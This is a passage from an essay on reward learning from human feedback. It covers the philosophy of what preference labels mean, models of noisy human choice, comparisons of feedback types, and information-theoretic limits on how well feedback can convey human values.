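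In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) uses a similar idea to decide what task a language model performs. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and the news had barely spread. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams argues that the model's training history determines which of these tasks it is performing. Pre-training reinforces probable continuations, whether or not they are true. RLHF reinforces answers that people chose partly for their meaning. On this view, human feedback adjusts the model's behaviour and also helps determine what counts as a correct answer.

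Demski (2023), in *Teleosemantics!*, drops the reference to biology and proposes that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. On this account, a map is about a city, and not the reverse, because the mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the city, even though each carries the same mutual information about the other. The account also separates what a remark means from what it reveals. Someone who blurts out "your hair is a mess" may reveal dislike, but the remark is about the hair because the speaker chose the words to fit it.

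On the signalling analysis, a signal's meaning is just the probabilistic information it provides. Demski had criticised this analysis for failing to define lying, and Davis illustrates the problem in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*. Of every five times a speaker says "dog", they point to a dog four times and to a tree once. A child could conclude that "dog" means "80% dog, 20% tree", or that it means dog and the speaker lies a fifth of the time. The frequencies fit both conclusions, but the signalling analysis seems to favour the first.

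Demski admits that lying is a problem for the new theory as well. Liars choose words for the beliefs they will produce, not for accuracy, so by the theory's definition their words should not mean what they appear to mean. Demski answers that a liar's words get their meaning from the community's efforts to keep words accurate by correcting misuse and discouraging lies. Labelling instructions and quality checks play a comparable role for annotators by setting a standard that a careless label can fail to meet, even if the annotator was not trying to be accurate.

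### The correlation a system needs

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that teleosemantics covers only things that have undergone natural selection and makes meaning depend on the past. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing. A system's *viability* is its ability to stay in an orderly state, which they measure as the negative of its entropy. They imagine scrambling some of the correlation between the system and its environment, then checking the system's viability after a set time. The amount of semantic information is the least correlation that keeps viability at the level it would have reached without scrambling.

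Moving rocks to different fields barely affects whether they crumble within a year, so a rock has almost no semantic information. But moving a bird that has hidden food to a random forest makes its memories useless and its death more likely. Suppose the bird's brain shares 10 bits with its home forest, and the bird needs only 3 of them to find its food. Then 3 bits are semantic, and the bird's *semantic efficiency* is 0.3. Information can also have negative value, as it does for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

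This measure doesn't transfer directly to a reward model, whose existence doesn't depend on accurate labels. A developer could replace viability with a score of how well the system serves people, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject goals imposed from outside as a basis for intrinsic meaning. Scrambling would still be useful as an experimental method. A developer could remove from a set of labels everything that answer length predicts, retrain the model, and check whether it serves people any worse. If it doesn't, the removed information wasn't helping the model serve them.

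### Why the code matters to a learner

Godfrey-Smith observes that there is no point in keeping a channel open unless its messages can guide actions or inferences. A channel can carry full information about the states and still guide a receiver badly. If a sender swaps two signals that match two states perfectly, the signals' mutual information with the states stays the same, as it did for the annotator who marked the worse answer every time. But a receiver that keeps its old rule now takes the wrong action every time.

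Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig proved a version of this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (November 2026). They consider a person who pursues a goal in an environment that a robot partly controls. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the goal and the resulting course of events, or how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from what happens. In their smallest example, there are two equally likely goals. The person achieves the intended goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An onlooker can therefore identify the goal with certainty 90% of the time and learns nothing about it otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

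Suppose someone rewires the interface so that pursuing either goal produces what pursuing the other used to produce. Revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero. The theorem extends this to any number of equally likely goals, provided that the rewiring moves every goal and that, before the rewiring, pursuing one goal never achieved another. So a statistic that stays the same when the goals change places cannot guarantee success.

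Reliable success does guarantee that outcomes reveal people's goals. In the example, a 90% success rate guarantees at least 0.53 bits of information about the goal. Channel capacity is an even weaker guide than how much outcomes reveal about goals. In another example, a robot can give a person control of either seven switches irrelevant to any goal or the means to reach any of four goals. A robot that maximised capacity over three steps would choose the switches, which provide 9 bits but reveal nothing about the goal. The useful controls provide only 3.7 bits of capacity over the same three steps, but reveal the full 2 bits needed to identify the goal.

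Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study how goals affect events, but the relabelling argument also applies to training models on labels. A learner with the wrong code needs outside evidence to correct it. With two signals and two states, there are two possible one-to-one codes, so one bit is enough to identify the right one. With eight of each, there are 40,320, and identifying the right one takes about 15.3 bits. That is very little compared with a dataset of a million labels, but the labels alone may not provide it. Developers get it from the instructions they gave annotators, test questions with known answers, and what the base model has already learned about how people talk.

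### Reports, instructions and clicks

A preference label may be a report and an instruction at once. Millikan calls signals that are both descriptive and directive *pushmi-pullyu* representations.

Whether a label is a report or an instruction matters when the learner has other evidence. Suppose a rater prefers an answer that gives the wrong date for a treaty, and the model has good evidence for a different date. If the label is a report, the model can infer that the rater missed the error. If the label is an instruction to answer in the same way, the rater's knowledge of history is irrelevant, and the model has to work out whether to copy the answer's length, its confident tone or the date itself. RLHF first fits a reward model as if the labels were reports that are sometimes wrong, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards whatever scores well, as if the scores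 were instructions.

Functional content depends on what the sender and receiver each gain, which gives an awkward result for paid annotation. A contractor who earns the same fee whatever the developer does with a label never gets more than the baseline, so by Shea and colleagues' definition the label has no content that contractor and developer share. One can still calculate a separate content for the developer. Paying only for labels that match a reviewer's gives the contractor a stake in the outcome, but the contractor then earns money when the reviewer would agree, which is not quite the same as when the chosen answer is better.

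Clicks are a harder case because someone who opens a link or copies a chatbot's answer usually wants to read the page or use the text, and may not know that a system is learning from the action. Biologists call such evidence a *cue* rather than a signal. Mosquitoes find mammals by the carbon dioxide mammals exhale, but mammals did not evolve to exhale it for that purpose. A click has informational content from the start because it changes the probabilities of hypotheses about what the user wants. On theories that tie content to use, however, it is not yet a message to the learner and so cannot be a false one, though the learner can still draw a false conclusion from it.

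This can change once users notice the effect. If people start clicking on videos to get more of the same, or avoid a video they would enjoy to keep similar ones away, they are adjusting their behaviour to the learner's response, and their clicks begin to work as instructions. A system that reads all clicks the same way will misread either these users or those who have not adjusted.

### Showing and doing

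People also act differently when they mean to teach. Ho and colleagues (*Showing versus Doing*, 2016) had participants move through a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours were safe and others cost points. Some participants just did the task, while others had to show an observer how it worked. Those showing the task chose routes that made the rules clearer, even when a more direct route was available. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which assume that the person is only doing the task, also learned more from the deliberate demonstrations.

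A learner that wrongly assumes it is being taught can draw baseless inferences. Suppose a person who is not teaching walks straight to the goal and never steps on a blue tile because none is on the way. A learner that expects a lesson may infer that blue is dangerous, reasoning that a teacher would otherwise have shown that it was safe.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that when a learner shares a person's payoff but cannot tell whether the person is teaching, it is more robust to assume they are not. A learner that makes this assumption, called a literal learner, does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is just acting, because a teacher picks actions that help it. A learner that assumes the person is teaching does best when that is true, but otherwise it does no better than a literal learner and often worse. Experiments with human data supported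 the result.

The theorem supports treating clicks as ordinary behaviour unless there is evidence that users mean to teach the learner. It is less useful for contractors, whose payoffs can differ from the developer's.

### Swampman and other objections

In the best-known objection to teleosemantics, a freak event in a swamp assembles loose matter into a perfect copy of a living man. This copy, Swampman, behaves and seems to think like the original but has no evolutionary history, so on the standard theory his thoughts are not about anything. Many people find this hard to accept. A machine version would be a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained reward model.

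In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski discusses several replies. The philosopher David Papineau argues that teleosemantics is a claim about the actual world, like "water is H₂O", which an imaginary liquid that behaved like water would not refute. Demski adds that Swampman's brain would soon start correcting his thoughts against his surroundings, which would give them a history. One could also drop the history requirement and ask only whether a thing's structure looks optimised to fit the world. Swampman's thoughts would then have content, but so would "1+1=2" if drifting gas particles happened to spell it out. Demski treats this as a choice between definitions. The choice seems to matter little for feedback, because labels and trained models have histories that developers can usually find out.

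A more practical objection is that the history of a signal's use can support several contents. Pietroski imagines the kimu, creatures with a mutation that makes them enjoy the sight of red. Every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in them represents the absence of predators, since that is what helped them survive, although it seems more natural to say that it represents red. Similarly, if a company keeps collecting a certain kind of label because the resulting model retains subscribers, then on such a theory the labels arguably mean "this will retain subscribers", whatever the raters thought they were judging.

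Neander raises the opposite worry, that Millikan's contents are too specific. A frog that snaps at a fly benefits only if the fly is not infected and no crow is nearby, so perhaps its signal means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so its visual system cannot have the function of reporting them. The same reply limits what feedback labels can mean. If raters cannot check a proof, their labels cannot have the function of reporting that it is valid, even if the developer asks for valid proofs. At most, they report that the proof looked valid. Williams's argument about pre-training supports the same limit, since a flaw that every rater missed would not affect training on those labels.

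## The view that feedback is noisy evidence of a reward function

Engineers who train reward models usually assume that a person has a reward function, that each piece of feedback measures it imperfectly, and that the errors cancel out as feedback accumulates. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a competition in England, described by Galton in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox. Many guesses were far off, but the average of all 787 was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

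### Errors that average out

Labels can behave like those guesses. Suppose that annotators judge independently and each picks the better of two answers 75% of the time. A majority vote of three annotators is then right 84% of the time, rising to 97% with 11 annotators and 99.7% with 25. Developers don't need 25 votes on every pair, because a reward model combines evidence from different pairs. If people tend to prefer answers that admit uncertainty, the model can learn this from thousands of pairs with one label each, even if a quarter of the labels are mistakes.

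Reward models tolerate random labeling errors. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of the labels are reversed. With 30% reversed, the models reached 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. These figures slightly overstate the models' tolerance, because guessing gets half the pairs right. A model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its best accuracy but loses about a third of its lead over guessing.

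Reversing labels at random weakens a majority preference but does not overturn it, as long as fewer than half are reversed. If 90% of the labels favour answer A and someone reverses a random 30% of all labels, A still gets 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. In Shen and colleagues' models, the predicted probabilities likewise moved towards 50% as the noise increased but mostly stayed on the same side of it.

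Ordinary annotators are well within this range. Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates of 73% and 76% from earlier projects. If each pair has a right answer and annotators err independently, two people who agree that often are each right about 85% of the time.

Independence matters more here than accuracy. Galton's crowd did well because its errors fell on both sides of the true weight. If the ox had looked 50 pounds heavier than it was, the average would have been about 50 pounds too high, and more guesses would not have helped. Liu, Pan and colleagues rule out such a shared error by formally requiring that, for every pair of answers, the average label equal the share of the whole population that prefers the first answer. This only makes the labels a fair sample of opinion, whereas the ox's weight did not depend on anyone's guess. Inferring a reward function from those opinions requires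 a further assumption about how people choose.

### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one such assumption for many kinds of feedback. A person picks an option c from a set of options C with probability

P(c) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′))

where R(c) is the expected reward of what c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably the person picks good options. Suppose there are three routes for a robot, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If β is 1, the person picks the best route 67% of the time, the second best 24% and the worst 9%. If β is 3, the best route gets 95%, and if β is 0, each gets a third. The learner starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule after every choice.

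Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the learner knows only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best available reward. Many probability distributions fit that fact, and the formula above is the one with the greatest entropy, which means it adds the fewest assumptions. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. This is a reason to use the formula when one knows little about people's mistakes, but it is not evidence that people make mistakes in this way. The formula implies that errors are rarer when they lose more reward, but an annotator who doesn't know when a treaty was signed may prefer the wrong date however much the error matters.

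When the options are two outputs and β is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Other kinds of feedback differ in what the options are and what each option represents.

| Signal | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | The two outputs on the screen | The output itself |
| Reward or punishment | Reward, punish | Reward: what the system did. Punish: what the person expected it to do |
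| Demonstration | Everything the person could have demonstrated | The behaviour itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given a robot's arm | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off switch | Press, don't press | Press: the path so far, then standing still. Don't press: the full planned path |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | A random pick from the behaviours that fit the words |

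Jeon and colleagues cover only this two-valued rating, but a five-point scale can fit too. A score of 4 amounts to two comparisons. The rater prefers the answer to one that barely earns a 4, and prefers one that barely earns a 5 to the answer.

Under the formula, even an off switch can provide a good deal of information. Suppose standing still has a reward of 0, and a robot considers it equally likely that finishing its planned path has a reward of −3 or +1. If β is 1, the person presses the switch 95% of the time in the first case and 27% of the time in the second. A press therefore raises the probability that the plan is bad from 50% to 78%. If the person was paying attention and didn't press the switch, the probability falls to 6%.

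A person's choice of one kind of feedback over another is also evidence. If someone switches a robot off when they could have nudged its arm, that suggests a nudge would not have been enough.

### The rule that supplies the meaning

The last column of the table gives the rule for matching each signal to a behaviour, which Jeon and colleagues call the *grounding function*. Their theory assigns rewards only to behaviour, so a push, a press or a sentence has to stand for some behaviour before the formula can apply to it.

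Their treatment of praise shows how much depends on the rule. Experiments suggest that people reward and punish behaviour relative to their expectations. A trainer might praise a new robot for crossing the room in a minute and scold it a month later for taking just as long. A literal learner, which treats praise as a reward of +1 and punishment as −1, would have two contradictory scores for the same behaviour. With the grounding in the table, a learner would interpret the praise as a comparison with a low expectation and the scolding as a comparison with a high one. These are consistent, though the learner would still have to guess what the trainer expected.

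Instructions also need more than a literal reading. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted the robot to stay still could have said so. Because the formula compares the instruction with the alternatives, the learner can infer that the person wanted something else.

Reward-rational choice takes the grounding function as given, whereas theories of functional content try to explain where such a rule comes from. Suppose the robot's owner switches it off every night at bedtime. Under the grounding in the table, the robot treats each press as evidence that its plan was bad, and after ten presses it would be almost certain. More feedback makes the mistake worse because the error comes from the interpretation rather than from noise. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with the options, since a learner that is wrong about what the person could have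 chosen will draw the wrong conclusion from their choice.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) also treats feedback as a measurement that a system has to translate into reward. In the paper's account, each measurement depends on the person's state, including what they know and how tired they are, and on the interface and the agent. A complete grounding function would need all of this information, but most preference datasets record little of it.

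### How much each kind of signal can carry

The number of values a signal can take limits how much information it can carry. One comparison carries at most log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and a five-point rating carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A demonstration chosen from 1,024 *trajectories*, or complete courses of action, carries at most 10 bits. Ten words of written feedback, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, could in principle carry almost 100 bits.

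Actual yields are lower, partly because people use some options more than others. If 1/2 of ratings are 4s, 1/4 are 5s, 1/8 are 3s, 1/16 are 2s, and 1/16 are 1s, a rating has an entropy of only 1.9 bits.

Noise further reduces the information in feedback, especially when there are many options. Suppose one of the 1,024 trajectories is the best, the others all have a reward 4.6 lower, and the learner has no idea which one is best. With β at 1, a person comparing the best trajectory with any other would choose it 99% of the time. But when the person can demonstrate any of the 1,024, the small probabilities of choosing each of the others add up, so they would demonstrate the best one only 9% of the time. The demonstration would carry about 0.46 bits, compared with 8.6 bits if the gap were twice as large. Real demonstrators probably don't make more mistakes just because there are more ways to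 make them, so the lower figure may reflect a flaw in the formula more than how people behave.

Much of the variation in a signal may also have nothing to do with the reward. A learner choosing among eight reward functions can gain at most 3 bits about the reward from any signal, even a demonstration with 1,024 possible values. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a rug. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal can show that the person dislikes the robot crossing the rug, but not how much they value reaching the goal. A demonstration shows both, because the person could have demonstrated a path that stopped short of the goal.

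Finer scales do help in practice. Liu, Pan and colleagues used a large reward model to estimate how strongly people would prefer one answer to another, then generated labels from those estimates on scales of two, three and five levels. They trained a small Llama model on each set of labels and tested it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark that differed from the training data. Its accuracy was 76.7% with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five, compared with 81.9% when it learned directly from the estimates. On data like the training set, going from two levels to five improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The generated labels met the unbiasedness condition by design, but human labels may not meet it. To bring annotators closer to it, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This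 in effect gives the annotator and the learner the same grounding function.

Jeon and colleagues tested demonstrations against comparisons in simulated grid worlds, where the reward depended on three colour values. Over ten questions, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons were slower but more precise. A learner that could ask for either did better than one limited to demonstrations, and it needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons. The simulated people never made mistakes, which favours demonstrations if the noise calculation above is right.

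The broadest comparison so far comes from Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, mostly walking robots and highway driving:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which gave a reward for a whole group of similar situations
- comparisons between two such groups

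Each dataset had 10,000 segments of behaviour or 10,000 descriptions. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then used each model to train an agent.

Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. The two kinds of description generally worked best, although demonstrations did better in one swimming task. When the researchers added noise, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. But each simulated description included the average true reward for its group as a number, which few people could supply. A fairer test would have people write the descriptions.

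More surprisingly, a reward model's correlation with the true reward was a poor guide to how well the agent performed. In the Humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated only weakly with the true reward. In the Ant task, the correlation was high but the agents did worse. Averaging the six reward models, one for each kind of feedback, matched the best single kind in one environment but did no better than a typical one in another.

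### Choosing what to ask

A learner can get more information from each answer by choosing its questions. The usual method estimates, for each possible question, the mutual information between the answer and the reward function. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and a question asks the person to choose between A and B. If both reward functions predict that the person will choose A 90% of the time, the answer provides no information about which is correct. The same is true if both predict an even split, even though the learner can't guess the answer. If one predicts A 90% of the time and the other predicts B 90% of the time, the answer provides 0.53 bits. The learner asks the question with the highest mutual information, updates its beliefs, and repeats the calculation. It can also account for how much of a person's time each kind of question takes.

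The question that gives a learner the most information may improve its behaviour less than another question would. Suppose a household robot is 90% sure that its owner minds it crossing the rug, so it takes a detour that adds a minute to every trip. It also has no idea whether the owner would prefer it to drive over grass or gravel, but it never leaves the house. If the owner always answers correctly, asking about the rug gives the robot 0.47 bits and asking about the garden gives it 1 bit. A robot that maximises information therefore asks about the garden and learns nothing it can use, even though asking about the rug has a 10% chance of saving a minute on every trip.

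Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe an earlier remedy in which the learner looks for two plausible reward functions whose best trajectories would each score badly under the other, then asks the person to choose between those trajectories. This requires finding the best trajectory for any given reward function, which is often impractical. The paper's own method chooses the question whose answer should leave the remaining reward functions as similar as possible in behaviour. Reward functions can count as similar if, in the setting where the system will be used, they predict the same choices or rank trajectories the same way.

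They tested it in three simulations, with simulated people whose answers matched the true reward about 95% of the time:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution after training.
- In a feeding task, the learner worked out where a robot arm should hold a spoon, then had to apply this to another model of arm.
- In a language task, the learner compared comments from a veterinary forum on Reddit, then had to judge comments from a philosophy forum.

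The new method beat information gain in all three tasks. But in the language task, the version designed to predict choices also did best on the measure the ranking version was designed for, so it is not always clear which definition of similarity to use. Ellis and colleagues leave extending the method to large neural networks for future work.

### Asking which features mattered

A label shows which output a person prefers but not why. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also asked for the reason. In their main task, a learner must work out which mushrooms a forager likes. Each mushroom has six features, such as colour, smell and weight, each with three possible values. The forager picks one of two mushrooms, compares them feature by feature, and states which features mattered.

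The learner treats any feature that the forager leaves out as irrelevant to that choice. If the forager prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy red one because of the colour, they should also prefer a heavy green one to a light red one. The learner can add this comparison to its training data without asking. If the forager names one feature and the mushrooms also differ in the other five, a single answer yields 32 training pairs. These pairs are not independent observations, but naming the features does provide information. If each of the six features is as likely to matter as not, naming those that matter can provide up to 6 bits, while the choice of mushroom provides at most 1.

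In simulations, the full method needed fewer examples than learning from labels alone, and the difference was largest when only one feature mattered. The method also did better on a flight-booking task with descriptions that people wrote, such as a request for the fewest stops. A language model converted these descriptions into lists of relevant features.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, and asked each of them 30 questions about mushrooms. The answers again produced better reward models when people explained their choices. Those who compared every feature without describing what mattered found it harder to express their preferences, were more frustrated and took longer than people who only picked a mushroom. Those who also described the important features in words showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time, but with groups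 this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The participants were also following reward functions the researchers had given them, which is easier than explaining one's own values.

The method assumes that if someone doesn't mention a feature, it doesn't matter to them, but a forager may fail to mention smell because they forgot. Peng and colleagues also note that some preferences don't break down into features. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having any view on size or bounciness.

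### What users' written replies add

Chatbot users often explain what is wrong without anyone asking. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 real conversations and found that most of what users wrote in later turns contained feedback, usually negative. They then tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests that had led to complaints, given either the request alone or both the request and the complaint. The researchers trained two smaller models on these answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench.

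These are the scores for models trained on conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chatbot use:

| Model and test | Answers written without the complaint | Answers written with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B on MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B on MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B on WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B on WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, the simple test, but lowered them on WildBench, the hard one. In a second collection of conversations, they made little difference on MT-Bench and again lowered the WildBench scores. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows these requests less closely.

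Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results underrate written feedback because the evaluation is flawed. They had two models revise faulty answers with and without the user's reply. In 1,000 cases from real chats, the larger model fixed 70% of the problems without the reply and 89% with it, while the smaller model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it.

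They also planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions to vary how much the feedback revealed. Telling the larger model only that its answer was wrong raised the share of errors fixed by about 3 percentage points, telling it what was wrong raised the share by about 6, and explaining how to fix the error raised it by about 9. For the smaller model, the gains were about 10, 17 and 32 points. Being told only that an answer is wrong is close to getting a thumbs-down, so most of the value of a written reply in this experiment came from its content.

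Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a strong language model to judge which revision was better. On real chats, the judge preferred the corrected answer only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. They found that judges tend to favour stylistic changes and to miss errors they could not have fixed themselves. Such a judge could hide a real benefit of feedback in other studies, including the WildBench result, which GPT-4 scored.

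The case is stronger for planted errors than for real chats. The researchers used another language model to judge whether a revision had fixed a problem. Its verdicts on planted errors agreed well with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but on real chats the kappa was only 0.24. In addition, the test for real chats was whether the revision addressed the user's reply, which is easier for a model that has seen the reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also measured improvements to individual answers, whereas Liu, Zhang and Choi trained models and tested them on new questions, and a reply that is very useful for fixing one answer can still be a poor guide to answering the next question.

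A user's reply often shows what that user wants without showing what other users want. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The reply is excellent evidence of what that user wants, but a model that learned from it to make every pasta recipe vegan would have learned the wrong lesson. When they had a language model sort real replies, it classified only 48% as containing a lesson that applied to everyone who asked the same question.

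### When more data recovers the reward

Under certain conditions, a learner that keeps collecting feedback is guaranteed to find the true reward function:

- The true reward function is among the candidates, and the learner starts by giving it a probability above zero.
- The observation model is correct, including the options, what they stand for, and the value of β.
- Once the reward function is fixed, each answer is independent of the others.
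- The reward function doesn't change while people are giving feedback.
- For every wrong candidate, some fixed share of the questions are ones where it predicts different answers from the true one.

The proof is short when the list of candidates is finite. Each answer multiplies the odds of the true candidate against a wrong one by the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the two candidates. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes by the logarithm of this ratio, and the average change is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive whenever the two candidates make different predictions. By the law of large numbers, the odds in favour of the true candidate then grow without limit.

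Suppose the true reward function predicts that people choose A 75% of the time and a wrong one predicts 60%. Each label adds an average of 0.072 bits to the log odds in favour of the true one. Starting from even odds, the odds are typically about 150 to 1 in its favour after 100 labels and over 20,000 to 1 after 200. If the wrong one also predicts 75%, the labels don't change the odds, however many are collected. Many different reward functions may make the same predictions.

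The Bradley–Terry model lets a learner predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, each gap in reward is about 1.1, so the gap between A and C is about 2.2, and people should choose A over C 90% of the time. Enough labels will determine all the gaps in a set of answers if a chain of comparisons links every pair. Labels that only compare recipes with recipes and essays with essays can't show how a recipe compares with an essay.

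The kind of label affects how fast a learner converges on a reward function but not which function it reaches. Liu, Pan and colleagues proved that a given reward model has the same average loss in the long run under any scale that meets their unbiasedness condition. Finer scales make a model less likely to fit noise when data is limited.

More data doesn't always help in the way the theorem might suggest. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, doubling the training data improved accuracy on similar data, by 2.4% to 4.7% in the dataset that gained the most. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from a dataset about safety did better than 140,000 from an older, more general one. More labels from one source reduce the random error in what that source measures, but the source may not measure what the developer wants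 to know.

We can check some of the conditions. In the example above, the model predicts that people choose A over C 90% of the time. If they do so only 70% of the time, the model is wrong about how people choose. The first condition can also fail because there is no true reward function. Metz, Lindner and colleagues raise this possibility for subjective and inconsistent preferences, such as those about beauty. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, which is wrong by ten percentage points even after a million labels.

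## The view that human judgement is too narrow a channel

Everything a learner finds out from feedback passes through someone's judgement. A rater who spends a few seconds on a comparison applies only some of their values and reports only part of their thinking. On a more pessimistic view than the view that feedback is noisy evidence, this limits how well an AI system can match human values, however good its learning method is.

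### A lower bound on error

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models feedback in two steps. A person's values lead to a judgement, and the judgement leads to a signal, which is all the learner sees apart from public context such as the prompt. The second step can't restore information lost in the first, so the signal carries no more information about the person's values than the step with the lower capacity allows. Cao expects that to be the step from values to judgement, citing research in economics and cognitive science on how people simplify decisions.

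Cao then applies Fano's inequality, a standard result that turns a shortage of information into a minimum rate of error. Suppose a person has one of M equally likely value systems and the learner has to name the right one. If the feedback carries I bits about which it is, then

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

One label from the annotator who is right 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits. If there are M = 2²⁰ (about a million) possible value systems, a learner with that one label is wrong at least 1 − 1.19/20, or 94%, of the time. n such labels about the same values carry at most 0.19n bits in total, so this lower bound on the error rate falls to about 48% after 50 labels and can't reach zero before about 100.

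The learner can still fail when the bound vanishes. But suppose 20 yes-or-no questions would single out the right value system, and the developer takes a majority vote of 25 independent labels on each question. With those 500 labels, the learner would identify the right system about 93% of the time.

Cao infers that serving people with varied values requires more capacity, since the information needed grows with log M, where M is the number of value systems. This growth is slow compared with the size of real datasets. Doubling M adds one bit, or about five labels. Even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ value systems, the bound could vanish after about 5,300 labels.

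The formula above also treats every wrong answer as a complete failure. Cao's general version multiplies the bound by the smallest loss that a wrong choice can cause. If the value systems are rankings of ten items and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order, two rankings can differ on just one of the 45 pairs. Although there are 3.6 million rankings, the bound after one label guarantees only that the error is at least about 2%. A learner that can't identify someone's values exactly might therefore still act almost as they would wish.

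Cao pairs this floor with a ceiling on error, which is the model's error on its training feedback plus a penalty. The penalty depends on how much the model learned from the dataset, which Cao limits to the number of signals times their capacity, plus some smaller terms. With 0.19 bits per signal, the resulting penalty stays above 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 however much data there is, and a wider channel makes it larger. The ceiling therefore guarantees very little, although a learner may do much better. Cao also suggests that a model that has learned all the useful signal will start to fit its raters' quirks, and that this could explain why chatbots flatter people. The proofs are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it.

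### Whether more labels can cross the bound

Cao's best-known conclusion is that the floor does not depend on the size of the dataset, so more labels alone can't get a learner below it. This follows from the paper's setup, in which the learner makes each decision from one signal about one target, and every additional signal comes with a freshly drawn target. The theorem therefore fits a system that receives one label from each of a million people and has to identify each person's values from that label. Labels from another million people could help it estimate how common each value system is, but it would still have only one label per person.

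If a developer instead collects a million labels about the same values, the learner can use the whole dataset, so I grows with the number of labels, as in the 100-label example. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a bound for this case. The bound has the same form as Cao's but adds up the information from all the labels, and it holds even if the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers.

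Part of Cao's claim still holds when many labels depend on a single judgement. Suppose a rater skims the guidelines, decides what "helpful" means, and applies that rule to a thousand pairs. The labels may reveal the rule exactly, but they can't contain more information about the target than the rule does. If the rule contains 5 of the 20 bits needed, the error stays at 70% or more after any number of labels. More raters would help only if they formed their own judgements. The limit is tighter when a settled judgement contains less information about the target, and Cao leaves measuring that amount to future work.

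*NL-PAC* (2026), which studies supervision by language models, proves another version of the claim. Suppose two possible targets require different answers in a share D of cases, and the labels look the same whichever target is correct. Then no learner can guarantee an error below D/2 for both targets, however many labels it has. If the targets differ on 10% of requests, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is 5%, which it can achieve by picking one of the two targets at random.

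### Agents that make different distinctions

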